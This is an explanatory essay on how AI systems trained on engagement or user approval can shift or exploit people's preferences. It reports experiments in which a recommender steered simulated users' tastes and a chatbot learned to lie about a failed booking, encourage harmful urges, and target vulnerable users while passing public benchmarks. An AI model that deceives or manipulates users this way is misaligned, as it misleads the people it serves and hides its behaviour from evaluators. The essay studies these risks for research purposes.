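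This match is an interpretation, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it stretches the idea of a preference change. It treats the annotator as someone who returns to the same starting state before every comparison. If a whole reply counts as one step instead, the same training looks like myopic reward. If engineers fit a reward function to one user's initial wishes and then optimise long conversations for it, the closest match is initial reward. Real datasets pool answers from many people in many states, so the fitted function is a mixture that matches none of these exactly. Flattering chatbots fit the final-reward reading, but they would also result if annotators had always liked flattery. Recommender systems fit real-time reward more clearly, because clicks arrive while the person is using the system.

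### A simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether a recommender would act on such an incentive, using simulated users. Each user had a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and chose among the items on offer with some randomness, favouring those close to its taste. After each choice, its taste could move towards one it expected to be easier to satisfy. All users started with tastes near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

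The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over all ten steps of a run. They then trained a second version of each with two added goals, that the items users chose should also score well by their initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
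|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Whole run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step, additional goals | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Whole run, additional goals | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning over the whole run raised engagement by 31%. It also drove the users' tastes towards a single region, where they chose items that had, on average, slightly negative value by their earlier tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed their tastes in the same direction, but less far.

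The additional goals largely prevented this. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but the recommender that planned over the whole run lost 30%, which a company would notice. The high sums in the last two rows show that the training worked, not that users were better off, because those recommenders were trained to maximise that sum. Random recommendations are also a debatable standard, since they shift people's tastes too. In the simulation, they slowly moved users towards the opposite side of the circle.

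A company can't observe its users' tastes, so the researchers repeated the test with a model of how tastes change, trained on 7,500 recorded runs of slates and choices. A recommender trained against this model reached a sum of 15.52 with the simulated users when it had the additional goals, and 3.36 when it didn't. The model's prediction for the recommender without the goals was too high, at 7.17. Even so, it ranked both recommenders with the additional goals above both without them, so a company could use such a model to spot problems before launch.

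The researchers say that they designed the setting so that the system would act on its incentive, and that real users probably change in more complicated ways. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can find and exploit a way to shift preferences when one exists, but not how often one exists. In 2022 the researchers wrote that nobody had measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

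### Language models that learn from their users' approval

Chatbot companies can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users and was then trained on the conversations they rated especially high or low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, generated about 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation.

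| Conversation | What the chatbot learned to do | What this did to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket, when the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip | Gave her a false belief, or doubts about going |
| Therapy for a user tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Encourage the temptation | Supported a desire she already had |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme her view | Supported an opinion she already had |
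| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks | Led an undecided person to try it |

The model developed these habits within a few rounds, although at first it had almost always behaved acceptably in every kind of conversation except the last. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

In a second test, only some of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It gave everyone else sound advice, so its average behaviour looked fine. After training, the chatbots often scored no worse on public tests for flattery and toxicity, and in the 2% case the scores didn't change.

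The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up to 75% of the training examples, but it improved scores on the public tests, which could give a false sense of security. Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

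### Winning approval without changing preferences

These chatbots mostly learned to win approval, which is different from changing what people want. The user with the failed booking gave a thumbs-up because she believed she had a ticket. She would withdraw it if she learned the truth, but she wanted the same trip all along. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot went along with desires and opinions the users already had. It may have strengthened them, but the experiment didn't measure that.

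Harmful advice comes closest to an induced preference change, because an undecided person does something she might otherwise have avoided and then rates the conversation more highly. But the researchers built her good experience into the simulation, and they call that part of the set-up unrealistic. All the main conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the chatbots did not become noticeably more harmful.

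Testing on real users would have been expensive and, in conversations about drugs or violence, hard to justify. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. This evidence comes from real people, but it again concerns approval and false beliefs. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than paid annotators, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the individual annotator.

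An engineer could tell the two apart by asking the user the same question again some weeks later, with the full facts and without the assistant. If her answer returns to what it was, the assistant had won her approval through a false impression or a passing mood. If it doesn't, and similar people who never used the assistant haven't changed their answers, her preferences have probably changed. The question has to be about a view she already held, because an answer made up on the spot can change for no reason.

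The two problems need different remedies. Giving better information to the person who provides the feedback would help with the false booking. It would help much less in Bob's case, because once converted he could know exactly what the system had done and still approve.

### Whose preferences count

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

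The simplest answer is that the present Alice decides, because it is her life and an assistant that overrules her is treating her like a child. Parfit described a related view, the present-aim theory, which holds that it is rational for a person to act on her current aims and give no special weight to those she will have later. The difficulty is that the assistant may have shaped Alice's current aims. Carroll and colleagues imagine that it learned to soothe her worries about her health, because she reports more satisfaction when soothed than when constantly urged to eat vegetables. She is now sincerely content with a state that would have horrified her earlier self.

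Holding her to the earlier commitment avoids rewarding the assistant for that. People often ask others to keep them to a plan, and the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people enforce rules on themselves. Holding someone to a plan works well when she still agrees with it and only lacks the willpower to follow it. But if she has changed her mind for good reasons, it locks her into a plan she no longer agrees with, and an assistant that sees only her two requests can't tell which has happened.

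Philosophers who write about *nudges*, small interventions that steer people's choices, have proposed tests that use the judgements of both Alices. Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by her own judgement. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may pass this test, as Bob would, and suggests requiring her approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long series of actions and has the same drawback of ruling out help that someone would be grateful for only later.

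Pettigrew has also proposed that a person facing such a choice should take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves want. This gives no single self a veto, but someone must set the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that if she resets them at every decision, her plans may contradict one another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the more basic objection that the average treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores what makes those moments one life.

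Another option is to ask what Alice would want if she knew all the facts and had thought about them carefully. This handles deception well, since no informed customer would approve of a false booking, but it is much harder to apply to values. The most demanding versions require a judge who knows everything, and an engineer can't collect comparisons from such a person. Even informed preferences can change when someone takes up a new way of life or adapts to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

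*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that preferences are the wrong target. It proposes that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant that the people it affects should agree on. Such an assistant would still learn what Alice likes, but as information about how to help her. It would explain her options, admit when it can't say which is better, and let her values develop without manipulating them. The paper argues that much current training already works this way, because annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) supports the paper's conclusion by arguing that people form preferences partly through their interactions with a system, so a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that has shaped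 what they want.

A defender of preference learning can reply that the proposal has the same problem, because engineers would still learn the standard from people's judgements, which can drift, depend on the wording of the question, or change under the influence of AI systems. The proposal also relies on the condition "without manipulating them", which eight objectives failed to capture. Its one advantage over those objectives is that, if other people help to set the standard, an assistant can't lower it just by changing Alice's mind. The assistant could still lower it by changing the views of a whole society, and Carroll and colleagues note that their model could describe a society's values as well as one person's.

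Micah Carroll is an author of both papers at the centre of this debate and of both experiments, so their agreement that the problem is serious is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups would be. Their conclusions also differ somewhat. The paper on changing reward functions expresses doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour exists when preferences change, but it also expresses cautious optimism, because people manage to help one another acceptably without such a definition.

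An assistant that adds up rewards across all of a user's requests gains by steering her towards requests that are easy to satisfy. To weaken this incentive, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also suggests a system that ranks outcomes only when the series of requests is the same. Such a system would try to answer each request well, but it would gain nothing by changing what she asks for, because it would not rank one series of requests above another. It is still unclear how to build this into a large system.
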